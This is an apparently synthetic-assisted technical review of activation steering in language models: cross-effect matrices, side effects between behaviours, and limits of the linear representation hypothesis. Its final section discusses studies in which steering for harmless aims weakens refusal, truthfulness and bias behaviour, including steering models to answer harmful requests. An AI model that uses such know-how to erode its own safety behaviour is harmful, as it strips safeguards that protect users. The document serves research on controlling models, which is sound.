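The second line gives b = 0.5a. Substituting this into the first gives 0.85a = 1, so a is 1.18 and b is 0.59. We have to add more than one unit of the brevity vector because the expertise vector cancels part of its effect.

Now suppose the operator measured these effects on customer-service questions and the model then receives programming questions, where the brevity vector makes answers sound slightly more expert. The −0.4 becomes +0.1 and the other entries stay the same. With the old strengths, expertise changes by

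0.1 × 1.18 + 0.8 × 0.59 ≈ +0.59

The brevity vector alone, at strength 1, would have changed it by only 0.1. The correction has made the side effect about six times larger, much as a rudder link tuned for slow flight overcorrects at high speed. But an aircraft can measure its airspeed as a single number, while prompts differ in too many ways for one measurement to describe.

A side effect could realistically change sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect on a sizeable minority of samples. Researchers have blamed accidental correlations in the data, vectors that separate the two sets of examples poorly, and concepts whose geometry varies with context. Those reversals affected the behaviour the experimenter built the vector to change, so there is even less reason to expect side effects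 to keep the same sign.

The equations can also have a solution that nobody could use. Suppose the second vector instead lowers brevity by 0.9 and raises expertise by 0.4:

1.0a − 0.9b = 1

−0.4a + 0.4b = 0

The second line now requires equal strengths. One unit of each vector leaves expertise unchanged but raises brevity by only 0.1, so the operator needs 10 units of each to raise it by 1. The strengths must be this large because the vectors have nearly opposite effects and mostly cancel each other.

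If one unit is already a normal amount of steering, a strength of 10 is too large for any model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses difference-of-means vectors mathematically and checks its predictions on a range of models. Beyond some largest usable strength, the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens or gives output that hardly depends on the prompt. Large strengths also magnify measurement errors. If the brevity vector's true effect on expertise were −0.38 instead of −0.40, expertise would be off by 0.2 in this case, compared with about 0.02 in the original example.

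Real vectors for these two qualities do conflict, though probably not this badly. *ORBIT* (2026) found a cosine of −0.45 between a vector for concise answers and one for expert answers at layer 14. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite.) If the vectors had equal lengths, the probes pointed along them and the later layers changed nothing, both off-diagonal entries would be −0.45 and the strengths would be 1.25 and 0.56. These strengths are close to the first answer above and far below 10, but a real model's later layers do change the vectors' effects.

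*ORBIT* treats such angles as a reason not to add vectors together, since opposed vectors partly cancel, similar ones reinforce each other too much, and longer ones dominate. This is a good objection to adding vectors at the strengths that worked for each one alone. It is a weaker objection to solving for the strengths together, because the cross-effect matrix already accounts for lengths and overlaps.

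### Side effects of the vector and of the behaviour

The entry −0.4 could arise in two ways. One is that the vector contains something besides brevity. If the short answers in the prompt pairs were also more casual, the average difference within the pairs will include some casualness, and adding the vector will make the model both brief and casual. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how this happens even when the model has a clean direction for the desired concept. Models store many features in overlapping sets of directions, an arrangement called superposition, and a vector built from a limited set of examples can include other factors that occurred alongside the concept by chance.

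The other possibility is that brevity itself makes the answers sound less expert, as Cho and colleagues suspect. If so, any method of shortening answers could have this effect, even without a steering vector.

Adverse yaw has two causes that divide in a similar way. The ailerons create unequal drag, and the roll itself tilts the lift. A contaminated vector is like the unequal drag, and a better set of prompt pairs might fix it. Loss of expertise that follows from brevity is more like the tilt, and would remain even with a perfectly clean vector. This comparison is an inference from the analogy, not a published result.

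The rudder can cancel both parts of adverse yaw, because it only has to produce a yawing moment that offsets their total. In the linear account, a compensating vector can likewise cancel both kinds of side effect. But if an answer sounds less expert mainly because it is short, the easiest way for the model to sound more expert may be to write more. The expertise vector would then reduce brevity a lot, as in the example that needed strengths of 10. Side effects that come from the behaviour are therefore likely to be harder to cancel than the other kind.

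An experimenter could separate the effects of brevity from those of the particular vector by building several brevity vectors from different sets of prompts, adjusting their strengths until they shorten answers equally, and comparing the loss of expertise. Any difference in the loss would come from the vectors. A loss common to all of them would probably come from brevity, unless every set of prompts had the same flaw.

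Intuition may not reliably predict which behaviours follow from which. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. They found that largely separate internal directions controlled the models' reported appetite for risk and the risks they took, though one might expect a model that reports a greater appetite for risk to take more risks.

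Side effects that come from the behaviour also show a gap in the derivation. W describes how a push passes through the layers, but a model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A steered opening sentence can change the rest of the answer, even if the experimenter stops steering. Scores for finished answers include this effect, so the calculus behind W does not guarantee that they will scale and add.

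### The linear representation hypothesis

Many steering methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activations. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* explains that, in an influential version by Park and colleagues, concepts that don't logically interfere with one another can also have directions at right angles, given a suitable way of measuring angles. If this were exactly true of the vectors people use, steering one such concept would have no side effects on the others to cancel.

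*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes two more specific claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Composition as addition" means a model represents a combination of features by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means a stronger or more certain feature appears as a larger multiple of the same vector. These claims correspond to the two properties that the cancelling equations rely on.

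However, the equations don't require the full hypothesis. A steering vector doesn't have to represent a concept, as long as its effects scale and add over the strengths in use and stay roughly the same from prompt to prompt.

The distinction matters because steering vectors may not contain the concepts they are named after. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into features using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. Across four methods of making vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The problem could be the autoencoder rather than the vectors. Either way, the result suggests that operators can't find a vector's side effects by reading a list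 of its features and will have to measure them.

### How similarly layers respond to different prompts

The best evidence for a stable W comes from Skifstad, Yang and Chou's *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026). For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they calculated the Jacobian, which describes how that layer alone passes on a small change. If the Jacobian were the same for every prompt, a small push would have the same effect on every prompt, and an engineer would only need to measure it once.

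Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer and compared them in pairs. A few directions accounted for most of each layer's response, so they compared only those, giving more weight to the stronger ones. Each comparison produced a score from 0 to 1, and random matrices provided a baseline.

For unrelated prompts, the similarity between Jacobians reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it was more consistent across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B. When the researchers mixed code with Japanese text or with prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training, the Jacobians were more alike within each type of prompt than between types, but those from different types were still somewhat similar.

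This regularity is substantial, and without it there would be little point in measuring a cross-effect matrix on one set of prompts and using it on another. But with a score of 0.5, a side effect could still easily change size or even sign. Experimenters also commonly steer at the middle layers, and the push then passes through many more layers. Each layer's Jacobian differs slightly between prompts, and these differences can build up. The score also ignores the weaker directions, which could matter for a particular off-target behaviour.

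A separate problem is how large a push can be before the linear approximation fails. Skifstad and colleagues assume that the error at each layer is no larger than

½L × (size of the change in activation)²

where L depends on how sharply the layer's response curves. Doubling the change doubles its linear effect but can quadruple the error. The researchers estimated L from sampled runs of Gemma-2-2B and used it to calculate a limit on the total error, which held at every layer in ten test runs. On unusual prompts the approximation was less accurate and the limit became looser, although the model still followed the intended path. Their controller gets some of the credit for this, since it measures the activation at each layer and adjusts the push. Two strengths fixed in advance would have no such help.

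### Vectors that don't scale or add

Hewitt reported the most striking counterexamples in November 2026. In one experiment, he trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and only towards that task. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment.

This can't happen under the linear account, because doubling the strength would double every effect and leave the proportions between them unchanged. Assuming that each behaviour switches on once the push passes some threshold doesn't explain it either, because a push strong enough for the fourth task would also have switched on the other three. The aircraft equivalent would be a control that rolled the aircraft when the pilot moved it a little and raised the nose when the pilot moved it further.

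The other experiment is a bigger problem for compensating vectors. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for its own task, but whose sum steered for a third, unrelated task. Testing each vector separately would not have shown an operator what the two would do together.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a vector until it does what the experimenter wants. One objection is that such vectors are unnatural, and that the usual difference of means might behave better. Hewitt disagrees. He sees no reason to consider an average of activations more natural, since averages in spaces with so many dimensions are odd too. He adds that trained vectors steer better and damage quality less. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, and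 he allows that such a definition may exist.

This is a good reply if the hypothesis is meant to cover every direction in a model, or even to be a safe default assumption. The reply is weaker as a prediction about ordinary steering vectors. A search that can adjust thousands of numbers may find very rare directions, so the experiments show that badly behaved vectors exist, but not how often an experimenter would get one by averaging prompt pairs. Hewitt also says that some directions may be truly linear. But if trained vectors do steer better, people will use more of them, which makes his examples more relevant to practice.

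His results are also compatible with Skifstad and colleagues' results, because a Jacobian describes small changes around one activation. A vector whose effect switches from one task to another as it grows must at some point leave the region where a single Jacobian is accurate. Without settling what counts as natural, an operator could measure each vector at several strengths, and then both together. This would reveal most cases where their effects don't scale or add on the prompts tested.

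*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) provides some evidence about pairs of vectors that were not designed to cause problems. Applying two vectors at once weakened the expression of the intended traits by at least 15% with every method tested. One trait often dominated, and many outputs were somewhat incoherent. Only one method, scaling the vectors to length one and adding both at layer 20, kept the output coherent in both models with a moderate loss, and even then the traits were unbalanced.

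This can happen even when the vectors' effects add perfectly, as they do in the worked example, where using both vectors at strength 1 gives a brevity of 0.7 instead of 1.0 and an expertise of 0.4 instead of 0.8. To tell whether addition has failed, an experimenter would have to know how much each vector affects the other's trait when used alone. The incoherence is harder to reconcile with the linear account, which has no term for it.

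### Many vectors for the same behaviour

A further complication is that a behaviour doesn't determine its steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the linear approximation. Let J be the Jacobian from the steered layer to the model's output scores for each possible next token. If some vector v₀ has no effect on those scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

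J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ would work as well, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. No test of the model's output could identify one of them as the true direction for the behaviour.

To test this, they built vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They then added random vectors of length one at right angles to each steering vector and scored the resulting text. The average difference in trait scores was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 they had set as the threshold for a negligible difference. Some other tests found larger differences. With a larger sample of random directions, three of the ten combinations of trait and model averaged between 0.24 and 0.29. When they compared different types of prompt, some differences reached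 about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

They also compared the usual difference of means with a vector along the main axis of variation in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet the trait scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. In the linear account, two equally long vectors at that angle can have the same effect on a trait only if the component that influences the trait is less than half of each vector's length. Most of each vector would then affect something else, or nothing. A small difference could also mean that neither vector had much effect, so the comparison is most convincing where both clearly changed the trait.

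The most useful result for side effects is in an appendix, where Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far the output scores moved when they added a random vector of the same length as the steering vector and at right angles to it. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the scores by 44 units, and the extra vector moved them by another 41. For truthfulness, the figures were 113 and 118. These random vectors are clearly not the v₀ of the proof, which would not have moved the scores at all. Two vectors can therefore have similar scores for a trait while producing quite different output.

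A cross-effect matrix therefore describes a particular set of vectors, not the behaviours they are named after. A new brevity vector, built from new prompts, could shorten answers just as well but have different side effects, so the operator would have to measure its row again. If many vectors shorten answers equally well, an experimenter can look for one that changes expertise less, much as a designer can choose between ailerons that roll an aircraft equally well but differ in drag.

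## Measured side effects across many behaviours, and attempts to forecast them

To solve the cancelling equations, an operator needs the entries of the cross-effect matrix. Ong and colleagues measured these entries for 67 behaviours in three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found that side effects were common, and they could forecast some of them from ordinary unsteered text alone.

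### How to fill in a cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours range from general habits, such as asking clarifying questions, to specialised ones for coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. A behaviour can only change where it has a chance to appear, so Ong and colleagues used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks and borderline-harmful requests.

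A vector counted as working only if it moved its target behaviour in the right direction. Fifty-two vectors passed this test in each Gemma model, and 47 passed in Qwen. The operator therefore has no working vector for 15 to 20 of the behaviours, depending on the model, although vectors for other behaviours can still affect them.

For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact and picked five evenly spaced strengths within it. The model answered every prompt four times at each strength, giving 1,920 answers per vector and about 128,000 per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

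The next step was to fit a straight line to the scores for each prompt, with steering strength on the horizontal axis. The slope of the line is the change in score per unit of strength, and the average slope over the P prompts is one entry of the matrix:

Mᵢⱼ = (1/P) Σ slopeᵢⱼₚ

Some vectors tolerate much higher strengths than others, so Ong and colleagues multiply each entry by the width of that vector's range. The result is the total change in score from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering. Steering in one direction from the unsteered model should produce roughly half that change.

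They counted an entry as a side effect only if it passed a significance test that corrected for the thousands of comparisons. They also built the matrix twice from separate halves of the prompts. The entries ranked similarly in both versions, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and at least 99% of the largest effects had the same sign in both.

### The judge and the random-vector control

A second judge from a different model family re-scored part of the answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. This suggests that the results are not specific to one judge, though all three matrices use only the first judge's scores.

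The judge's agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 important behaviours by correcting a language model's draft ratings, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge reached the target correlation of 0.70 on only four behaviours: empathy, analogy use, simplicity for novices and detection of harmful intent. It missed the target on initiative and example-giving, which appear in most of the strongest side effects. Twenty answers is a small sample, but until someone repeats the exercise with more raters, the matrix can only be taken to describe how language models rate the answers.

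The researchers also steered with random vectors, which changed the scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This control covered just six entries of the matrix, and outperforming a random vector is an easy test to pass. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for specific tasks with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while the alternatives had almost no effect or the reverse effect. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54, a random one scored 0.18, and three other non-random vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Comparing the intended vector with only the random one would have made it wrongly appear specific to its task.

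The matrix partly deals with this problem, because each working vector serves as a comparison for the others. The rows differ, so meaningful vectors don't all have the same effects, although the rows have more in common than one might expect.

### How common and how large the side effects are

Ong and colleagues found a significant side effect in between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested, depending on the model, or about 22 per vector in Gemma-3-4B and about 32 in the other two models. The experiment could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 0.1 points, so the true share may be higher.

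Most of these effects were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Only 7% exceeded half a point in Gemma-3-4B, compared with more than 20% in the other models. A few were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to give clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied a lot between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed nine.

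Some pairs of behaviours are linked by definition, such as minimal answers and initiative, which could have inflated these figures. To check this, Ong and colleagues identified pairs that almost never scored high together in unsteered text. These pairs made up 12% to 17% of the side effects and about the same share of all pairs, so they were not overrepresented. Similar wording in the scoring instructions also poorly predicted which behaviours would affect each other.

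A smaller experiment shows one side effect in more detail. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, built vectors for ten personality traits. They steered a model with the vector for nervousness and had a judge score both nervousness and carelessness from 0 to 100:

| Steering strength | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervousness | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Carelessness | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 18.2 |

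Between strengths 0 and 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. Between strengths 0 and 1, the proportion was 24%, because carelessness rose by 7.7 points in each step while nervousness rose more in the second step than in the first. The proportion therefore depends on the strength, even though the side effect is easy to predict from one strength to the next.

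Feng and colleagues also tested a pair that they considered independent. They held the outgoingness vector fixed and varied the compassion vector, which changed extraversion by at most 1.2 points. But the model already scored 91 out of 100 for agreeableness, so the compassion vector had little room to raise that score. Per unit of strength, it changed agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6, or about 11% as much. This ratio isn't very different from the first pair's.

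Side effects also have to add when the operator uses two vectors. When Feng and colleagues combined the vectors for inventiveness and nervousness, carelessness reached 11.2, exactly the baseline of 2.8 plus the separate effects of 0.7 and 7.7. This is weaker support for addition than the exact match suggests, because inventiveness contributed only 0.7 points, less than the margins of error of about 1 to 1.6 points in their other experiment. A pair of vectors that each caused a large side effect would be a better test.

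There is stronger evidence that side effects scale with steering strength. In Ong and colleagues' data, a straight line fitted poorly for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A curve typically explained only another 6% to 8% of the variation.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports how far a steering vector shifted a 1.5-billion-parameter model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. At strengths of 10, 20 and 40, the divergence was 0.019, 0.076 and 0.303. It quadrupled each time the strength doubled, as expected if the effects were proportional to strength, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. A random vector of the same length caused more than half as much divergence, so adding a vector can alter the model's output considerably without moving it towards any particular behaviour.

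These results help answer how often a vector made by averaging fails to scale, which Hewitt's counterexamples left open. All the vectors here are averages, and most of their measured effects are close to proportional within the range that keeps text intact. Pairs of vectors have been tested much less.

### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in Ong and colleagues' matrix in all three models. Behaviours that involve elaboration, such as taking initiative, giving examples and explaining prerequisites, are at one end of the pattern, with minimal answers and punchy writing at the other. A vector that raises one of the elaborate behaviours tends to raise the others and to lower the terse ones.

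The pattern remained after the researchers corrected for any tendency of the judge to reward long answers. They estimated how its scores depended on length in unsteered text and removed that part, after which the pattern explained more of the variance than before, between 71% and 76%. In ordinary text, the main pattern among the 67 scores explained only about 9% to 10% of the variance. How much a steering vector lengthens answers closely tracks how strongly it pushes along the pattern. The likely explanation is that many vectors make the model include more or less material, whatever else they do.

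To estimate how many separate patterns there are, Ong and colleagues used the participation ratio:

effective dimensions = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

Each σ is the strength of one pattern. Five equally strong patterns would give 5 effective dimensions, and a single pattern would give 1. With the behaviours rescaled so that the most easily moved ones didn't dominate, the measured side effects had between 4.6 and 4.9 effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 for randomly shuffled matrices. Without the rescaling, they had only about 2.3, as expected when a single pattern holds 64% of the variance.

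This could seriously limit correction. An aircraft has a separate control for each axis of rotation, whereas the 52 working vectors in a Gemma model mostly push in about five different ways. Separating vectors with nearly proportional effects takes very large strengths, as in the earlier example that needed 10 units of each. An operator who tried to hold dozens of behaviours steady would probably meet this problem repeatedly. This is an inference from the shape of the full matrix, because nobody has solved its equations to find how large the strengths must be.

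There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. First, the weaker patterns are real. Between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects come mostly from outside the dominant pattern, and at least 80% keep their sign when the researchers remove it. Second, a shared pattern can make correction simpler. If a vector for an unrelated behaviour also makes the model ramble, initiative, examples and background explanation will probably all increase together, and a single compensating vector for terseness might reduce all three. This wouldn't help someone who was already steering for brevity.

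### Effects that differ by direction

Steering towards behaviour A may increase behaviour B while steering towards B reduces A. Ong and colleagues found this in 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. All 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B passed a stricter test, as did 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

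Cho and colleagues found the same thing with prompts when they compared all 144 combinations of their 12 styles. Telling a model to be expert made its replies seem more efficient, but telling it to be efficient made them seem less expert, with a win rate below 40%. They suggest that expertise naturally includes efficiency, while forcing efficiency removes the depth that expertise needs. Similarly, prompting for empathy made replies seem more impartial (57.6%), but prompting for impartiality made them seem less empathetic (40.1%).

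The cosine of the angle between two steering vectors is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot capture the asymmetry in their side effects. In Ong and colleagues' tests on held-out behaviours, the cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, and identifying it required measuring the side effects first.

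The angle between two personality vectors can be a poor predictor of their side effects. Feng and colleagues found a cosine of 0.60 between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness. If the vectors were equally long and the cosine predicted side effects well, the nervousness vector should have had about 60% of the carelessness vector's effect on carelessness. At strength 1, its effect was 7.7 points, less than 10% of the carelessness vector's 81. The scoring scale could account for part of the gap if the judge's carelessness scores rise sharply only after the push towards carelessness passes some threshold.

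Aircraft also have asymmetric cross-effects, so asymmetry doesn't undermine the comparison. Right aileron swings the nose left, while right rudder, held for a few seconds, rolls the aircraft right. Pilots cope with these effects even though they have opposite signs.

Opposite signs can even make the equations easier to solve. The earlier worked example, in which the brevity and expertise vectors worked against each other, needed strengths of 1.18 and 0.59. Suppose the expertise vector had raised brevity by 0.3 instead of lowering it:

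1.0a + 0.3b = 1

−0.4a + 0.8b = 0

The second line still gives b = 0.5a, but the first now becomes 1.15a = 1, so strengths of 0.87 and 0.43 are enough. The two vectors now reinforce each other. But because the effects are asymmetric, an operator who knows how A affects B still has to measure how B affects A.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects using the product from the linear account, r·(Wv), but they estimate r and W without steering the model. They first collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model. The judge scores every answer on the 67 behaviours, and the researchers record the activations at the layer where they would add a steering vector and at a second layer, four or five layers later.

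They then get r by training a linear probe for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the activation at the later layer. To get W, which they call a propagation map, they fit a linear formula that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. W summarises how the two layers vary together across ordinary text, which may differ from how the later layer responds to an artificial push, so W is not quite a Jacobian.

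Finally, they multiply the steering vector v by W to estimate the push at the later layer, then take the dot product of the result with each probe's weights. A large positive value means the behaviour should rise a lot, and a large negative value means it should fall a lot. The forecast ranks the behaviours and gives the direction of each change, but it doesn't predict how many points each behaviour will move.

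The researchers tested the forecast by hiding the measured side effects of one behaviour at a time and comparing the predicted ranking with the real one. The first figure in each cell is the rank correlation for a new steering vector, and the second is for a new off-target behaviour.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
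| Probe without the propagation map | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.35 / 0.37 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Reproducibility of the measurements | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.89 |

The forecast beats the plain cosine in every column, but its correlations are well below 0.79 to 0.91, the highest that the measurements' reproducibility would allow. For two off-target behaviours picked at random, the forecast would give the right order 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours whose probes worked reliably on ordinary text. For all 67, the correlations were between 0.16 and 0.30.

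The predictions look more accurate about the sign of an effect. Among the 10% of predictions with the largest predicted effects, Ong and colleagues found that the sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The sign was right at least 90% of the time when the actual effect was also among the largest, but these predictions covered only about a fifth of the largest actual effects.

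It's less clear that the new method is needed for this. On its own strongest predictions, the plain cosine got 66% to 75% of the signs right. In a matched comparison, the full forecast was ahead by 1 to 4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in each model. The full forecast is more clearly better at ranking side effects, and it covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

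Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and applied the same probes to the real change in activations, the correlations were still only 0.27 to 0.45, so a perfect propagation map wouldn't help much. Refitting the readouts to measured side effects raised the correlation for new vectors to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain information about the side effects, but probes trained on ordinary text miss much of it. A feedback system that relied on such probes would probably have the same weakness.

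Measuring the side effects of one new vector takes 1,920 steered answers, and forecasting them takes about as many unsteered answers. An operator with a single vector to check would do better to measure it. The forecast saves work when there are dozens of candidates, because the same probes and map work for all of them.

### Why size and sign have different predictors

In Ong and colleagues' data, the size of a side effect depended more on which off-target behaviour was affected than on which steering vector was used. The behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, compared with 5% to 15% for the vector. The researchers also tested several methods of predicting the five behaviours that each vector would change most. Choosing the behaviours with the largest average response to other vectors was right 42% to 54% of the time, while the forecast was right 25% to 34% of the time.

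The product r·(Wv) may explain this. If a behaviour's score is very sensitive to changes in the activations, its r is long, and almost any push will move the score a lot. But the length of r is always positive, so it can't determine the sign of the change. The sign depends on whether r and Wv point in broadly the same direction or in opposite ones, which varies from pair to pair. Initiative, for example, rises with vectors that make the model elaborate and falls with those that make it terse, so an operator can't predict which way it will go just from knowing that it is easy to move.

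Aircraft have a similar division. The size of a swing depends heavily on the tail fin, and its direction on what caused the yawing force. A pilot can predict the direction from one rule that holds for every roll, but the operator of a model has to work it out for each pair of behaviours. This parallel is an inference from the analogy.

An operator could combine the two predictors by keeping a list of behaviours that respond to almost every vector and using the forecast only to predict the sign of each response. Compiling the list requires measuring the side effects of other vectors in the same model. The matrix had a similar general shape in all three models, but the vectors with the most side effects differed, so a list from one model may not work for another.

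### Whether effects hold from prompt to prompt

These figures are averages over prompts, so a side effect of zero could mean that the behaviour never changes, or that it rises on half the prompts and falls on the rest.

Most studies of this question look at the steered behaviour. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested vectors for 36 behaviours on multiple-choice questions in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. They also built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines as low as 0.07, but they worked about equally well on average and all had the same unreliability.

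Researchers can partly predict which behaviours can be steered reliably. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences within individual prompt pairs all pointed in roughly the same direction. Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that steering fails when a behaviour doesn't correspond to a straight line in the activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* confirms in six newer models that activations can be used to predict how well steering works. It divides the squared length of the steering vector by the spread of the activations within each group of examples. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the steered behaviour responded. An operator could calculate it before steering, but nobody has tested whether it predicts side effects.

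*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at normal strengths. Raising the strength to 8 worked on almost all of them, but the answers often became incoherent or went off topic.

Other results are much more encouraging. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used vectors to make six models perform simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or past tense. He built each vector from one wording of the task and tested it on seven others. In the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy on opposites was 74% with both the original wording and the new ones. The largest drop was in English-to-Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%. Steering almost never reduced accuracy below that of the unsteered model. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* likewise reports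 a vector that helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Braun and colleagues counted any fall in the relative score of the intended answer, while Nadaf counted right and wrong answers, and a small push in the wrong direction often leaves the answer unchanged. Nadaf also reports accuracy at the best layer and strength, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. His prompts differ in wording but ask for the same thing, and a word's opposite is a much more definite target than a personality trait. So a vector for a well-defined task can still work when the prompt is reworded, but this is little reason to expect a vector for manner or attitude to work when the subject changes.

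Direct evidence on side effects is scarce. Ong and colleagues calculated separate effects for each of their six prompt sets in Gemma-3-4B, and the results from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.66. Much of this correlation came from the average effect for each pair of behaviours across all six sets. The correlation fell to 0.28 when they subtracted that average to leave only what was specific to each set, such as coding prompts or upset users.

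This low figure has two possible explanations. Side effects may differ little between types of prompt, in which case most of the remaining variation is noise and an operator needs only the average. Or they may differ substantially, but 16 prompts of each type are too few to measure the differences. Correction would be easier under the first explanation, but the data are insufficient to establish which is right.

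Cho and colleagues' prompting experiments give some support to the second. Side effects were generally stronger in everyday conversations than in conversations about tasks. For Llama 3, an instruction to be impartial raised the scores for most other styles in task conversations and lowered them in everyday ones. GPT-5-mini showed only weak side effects in task conversations, while Qwen3-8B showed strong ones in both settings. An instruction in a prompt may behave differently from a steering vector, but the correction in the customer-service example backfired because a side effect changed sign in the same way.

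If steering vectors behave the same way, an operator would need a separate matrix for each type of conversation, much as an electronic flight control system uses a different rudder setting for each airspeed. The operator would also need a way to recognise the type of conversation, and many more than 16 prompts of each type to estimate the matrix's entries accurately.

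## Tests of whether ordinary steering weakens safety behaviour

Making a model help with a crime is a more serious side effect of steering than making it give fewer examples, which is usually only a nuisance. Ong and colleagues' prompts included nothing worse than borderline-harmful requests, so their matrix provides little evidence about this. Other groups have tested it directly by steering models for some harmless purpose and then checking refusal, truthfulness and bias. They all found that safety behaviour got worse, in some cases much worse, but they disagree about whether anyone could have predicted which vectors would cause this.

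### Many safety behaviours at once

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *SteeringSafety*. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards one target at a time and measured the effects on other behaviours. Their 17 datasets cover harmful requests, bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattery and trying to prolong a conversation. The ICML 2026 version has 18 datasets.

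They compared five steering methods. Three add a vector to the activations, as in the usual recipe, but build it in different ways. The other two remove a direction from the activations instead. To measure side effects, Siu and colleagues calculate what they call entanglement:

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² )

Here n is the number of datasets outside the steered area, and y and y′ are the scores on one of them before and after steering. Squaring the changes removes their signs, so an improvement counts as much as a loss, and it gives large changes more weight. With 16 datasets, an entanglement of 5 could mean that every score changed by 5 points, or that one changed by 20 and the rest did not change.

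Two of the three targets, reducing hallucination and reducing bias, are things a developer might well want. The third, making models answer harmful requests, is not ordinary steering. Steering against bias was modestly effective (below 20%), perhaps because the models already scored well. It also changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen.

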